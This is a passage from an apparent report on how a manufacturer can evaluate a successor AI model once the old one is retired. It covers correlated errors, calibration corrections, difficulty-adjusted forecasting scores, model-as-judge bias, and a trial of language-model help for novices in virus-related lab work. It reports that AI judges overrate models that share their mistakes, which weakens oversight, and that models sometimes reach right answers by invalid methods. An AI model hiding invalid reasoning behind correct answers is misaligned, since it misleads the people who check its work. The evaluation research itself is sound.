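A company that still has access to the old model could send it the cases where the successor is most likely to do worse. Sheng and Lu sent back 10 per cent of cases in three tests. Only one test showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because sending cases back also loses some of the successor's improvements. The signal that best predicted where the successor would do worse differed between tasks and between updates, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. A company would therefore first have to find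 out which signal works for its own update.

Even a fault that has been shrinking for several versions can return. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often models reached correct answers to science questions by invalid methods. This became rarer with each new version of GPT and Gemini tested, and with each Claude Opus version up to 4.7, but Opus 4.8 did it more often than 4.7. A fault can also appear in one version and then mostly disappear. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much worse than earlier models at holding back advice in conversations about emotional problems, though the drop did not show in its overall score. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. So the manufacturer should keep testing for an old fault even after a successor passes the test.

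### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An old model's failures can help predict which cases its successor will get wrong only if the two models' errors are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors are strongly related. They compared 71 models from one public leaderboard on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In a larger set of 349 models, agreement was also higher between models with the same basic architecture.

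Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than they would at random because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Good models will also agree on an answer marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. But some pairs agreed too often for either explanation. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

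Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called *error consistency*, which allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. The two models in the table agree on 87 per cent of the 1,000 cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71 per cent. The error consistency is therefore (0.87 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.55, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases.

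Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and use the models' probabilities. They applied it to 130 models and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Later work on forecasting provides similar evidence. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts on Metaculus questions, though Grok 4's were less similar to the rest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure is weaker evidence of shared faults than it looks, because all three models' errors on a question depend on the same outcome. Suppose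 two forecasters answer about 50 per cent to every question, with unrelated random deviations of about 10 points, and half of the events happen. Both forecasts are far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though the forecasters share no fault.

Models do not always become more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how conventional models' one-word answers were. In four of six major model families, the answers became more conventional over successive releases. Claude's answers also did at first, but those of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the consensus again.

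The old model's errors are therefore a good place to start looking for its successor's errors. In the table, the successor is wrong on 55 per cent of the cases that the old model got wrong and on only 5 per cent of those it got right. Reviewing the old model's 200 errors would find 110 of the successor's 150. The other 40 are among the cases that the old model got right, so the manufacturer has to check some of those too. A random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one new error.

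When a fault affects a whole group of cases, the manufacturer can often test the successor for it directly. The old model put the average risk of failure at 20 per cent for suppliers with a loan due, but 32 per cent of them failed. If the successor also averages 20 per cent on the same 60 files, it has probably inherited the fault. If it averages about 32 per cent, it has either corrected the fault or read about the failures. The old record can't help with tasks that nobody trusted the old model to do, and a more capable successor is likely to be given such tasks.

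### Why a calibration correction may not carry over

Adding 12 points to forecasts for suppliers with a loan due would help the old model but could push a better successor's forecasts too high, as described earlier. The same problem affects a common correction for overconfidence, which moves every forecast *p* towards 50 per cent by shrinking its log-odds:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

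Here *q* is the corrected forecast, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer fits to past outcomes. With *a* = 0.5, a forecast of 95 per cent becomes 81 per cent. Suppose this correction is right for the old model, but the successor is already well calibrated.

| | Forecast | How often the event happens | Expected Brier score without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
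| Old model | 95% | 81% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Successor | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The correction harms the successor as much as it helped the old model. The successor's corrected score is still far better than any of the old model's scores, so a manufacturer that compared only the two models' final scores wouldn't notice the harm.

A model with a good Brier score may still need correction. Wang and colleagues point out that a forecaster can score well by separating likely from unlikely events and still be overconfident. Suppose a model gives half of the suppliers a 1 per cent risk and half a 99 per cent risk, when the true risks are 10 and 90 per cent. Its expected score is 0.10, which looks good. But if a second supplier is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 5 per cent, a buyer who relies on the 1 per cent forecasts will wrongly go without one every time.

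The manufacturer can fit a new correction by asking the successor old questions, unless its training data included the answers. If it did, the manufacturer can compare both models' forecasts for its current suppliers while the old model still runs. If the two models give each supplier nearly the same probability, they are about equally well calibrated on those suppliers, whatever happens to them, and the old correction works about as well for both. Similar averages aren't enough, because the models may assign high risks to different suppliers. If the forecasts differ, the manufacturer has no basis for applying the old correction and needs outcomes for the successor's own forecasts, perhaps starting with questions that resolve sooner.

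### Comparing models that answered different questions

The cleanest way to compare two models is to give both of them every question that either was asked, as described earlier, but this becomes impossible once the old model is retired and the successor has read the old answers. Comparing their raw average scores on separate sets of questions is a poor substitute. In a test of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2 per cent of the variation in Brier scores to the question and only 0.5 per cent to the model.

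Old results can still show how hard the old questions were. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that ForecastBench uses to adjust the score on question *i*:

adjusted score(*i*) = Brier score(*i*) − γ(*i*) + average γ

The term γ(*i*) is the estimated difficulty of the question, and adding the average difficulty keeps the scores on a familiar scale. For questions that ForecastBench generates from datasets, γ is a *fixed effect*, the part of the score that a statistical model attributes to the question after allowing for each forecaster's skill. ForecastBench estimates it from all the forecasters together.

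To do this for two models with no questions in common, the manufacturer needs at least one other forecaster that answered both sets. An open model can be this link because the manufacturer can keep its weights. In this invented example, the linking model's score serves as the estimate of difficulty.

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linking model (difficulty) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Old model | 0.14 | not asked |
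| Successor | not asked | 0.18 |

The successor's raw score is 0.04 worse, but the new questions are 0.08 harder. Subtracting the difficulty of each model's questions and adding the average difficulty of 0.16 gives the old model an adjusted score of 0.14 − 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.18 and the successor 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.14. After this adjustment, the successor is better by 0.04.

The adjustment also removes luck that all the forecasters share. If a bank collapses without warning and several suppliers fail, every model scores badly on those suppliers, and γ rises. But the method assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to every model's score, and that the linking model forecasts equally well over time. If outdated knowledge accounts for 0.03 of the linking model's decline on the new questions, those questions are harder by only 0.05, and the successor's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01.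 Using several linking models with different knowledge cutoffs would help reveal this kind of decline.

In March 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard began converting the average adjusted score into an index, 100 × (1 − √score), where higher is better. The old model in the example would get 57.6 and the successor 62.6. The index rescales the scores but relies on the same assumptions about difficulty.

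### What a trial with mid-2025 models shows about later ones

Some evaluations take so long that new models appear before they finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. Participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, without human guidance.

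The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with language models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without) and generally got further through the steps of each task.

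The models may have been useful even in 2025, despite the trial's result. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

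The study by Hong and colleagues shows even less about newer models. At the start, participants could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and Anthropic has since retired both Opus models. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 describes what models of that period did for beginners of that period, so 2.62 can't serve as an upper limit for models released since. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

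The success rate without language models will go out of date more slowly than the rate with them, because it doesn't depend on which model is current. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers writes that experts had disagreed about this baseline and expects it to make future trials easier to interpret (METR, 2026). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without language models and 27 per cent with them, and both groups of participants did worse. A future trial should still recruit its own comparison group, because the participants and the internet will have changed.

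The models' specific failures are the part of the record most likely to be out of date. In the DNA task, they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. An evaluator can check whether a successor still does this by giving it the saved requests and comparing its answers with the known solutions, without running another eight-week trial. Passing would show that one obstacle is gone, but not that beginners would now finish the work. Some obstacles also came from the users, 40 per cent of whom never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

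Success on computer-based biology tasks is a poor guide to success in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on such tasks from about 5 to over 17 per cent. A successor that does better on these tasks may also help more in the laboratory, but only another laboratory trial can measure by how much. Its result could change estimates of the danger considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold help with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

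### Penalties that arrive after the model has gone

Suppose an outcome shows that an old model gave harmful advice, but the developer has already retired the model. Penalising it in training would improve nothing, because it no longer gives advice. The outcome can now affect only later models, either when a developer trains a successor on the case or when a customer uses the case to choose between successors.

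A person who expects a penalty next year may be more careful today, but a deployed model's weights don't change in response to a penalty that nobody has applied yet. Earlier training or instructions might make the model act as if it expected a penalty, but that training or those instructions have to be in place before the model is deployed.

A developer may also release several more versions before the outcome arrives, and each may repeat the fault. METR's related proposal is to run long trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model. This works only if a developer can largely reverse a release, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. It can't recall the weights of an open model that people have already downloaded.

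The manufacturer can apply the same test to its own decisions. If it can cancel a contract at three months' notice, it can act first and learn from late outcomes. If it moves its casting moulds to a new foundry and the old one closes, it can't reverse the move, so someone should review a recommendation to move them before anyone acts on it.

Responsibility has to rest with people or organisations that will still exist when the outcome arrives. When it makes the decision, the manufacturer should record who approved the advice and which department will answer for the result, since the person who approved it may also have left by then. Its contract with the developer can settle who pays for which kinds of failure and require the developer to investigate faults after the model has been retired. A developer that has to pay for late failures has a reason to look for them early and test its newer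 models for them.

The successor shouldn't automatically inherit the old model's penalty. In the table of 1,000 cases, it corrected 90 of the old model's 200 errors, so those 90 are not a reason to reject it. It also shouldn't inherit the old model's permission to act without review, because it made 40 errors that the old model didn't.

### Checking a successor with related models

When an old model fails because of its training data or methods, the developer should check every model that shares them, including those whose outcomes are still pending. For example, if the old model underestimated the risk of loans because its training text covered only years of easy credit, a successor trained on the same text may do so too. So may a smaller model that the developer trained on that text, even if nobody considers it a successor.

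A related model is a poor checker. Suppose the manufacturer uses the old model to check the successor's 1,000 answers and reviews every case where the two disagree. They agree on 110 of the successor's 150 errors, so the check misses 73 per cent of them. A checker as accurate as the old model, but with errors unrelated to the successor's, would miss only 30, or 20 per cent. It would also raise 170 false alarms instead of 90, which would take more of the reviewers' time.

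Experiments show the same weakness when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It underestimates stronger models because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A model can therefore give a better successor too low a mark.

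Using a judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it is judging. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

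The names on the models aren't a reliable guide to how similar they are, as the pair from Google and Writer shows. The manufacturer can measure the similarity by giving the successor and each possible checker the same resolved questions and counting how many of the successor's errors the checker repeats. It must leave out questions whose answers either model may have read, since two models that remember the same outcomes may look more alike than they are on new cases.
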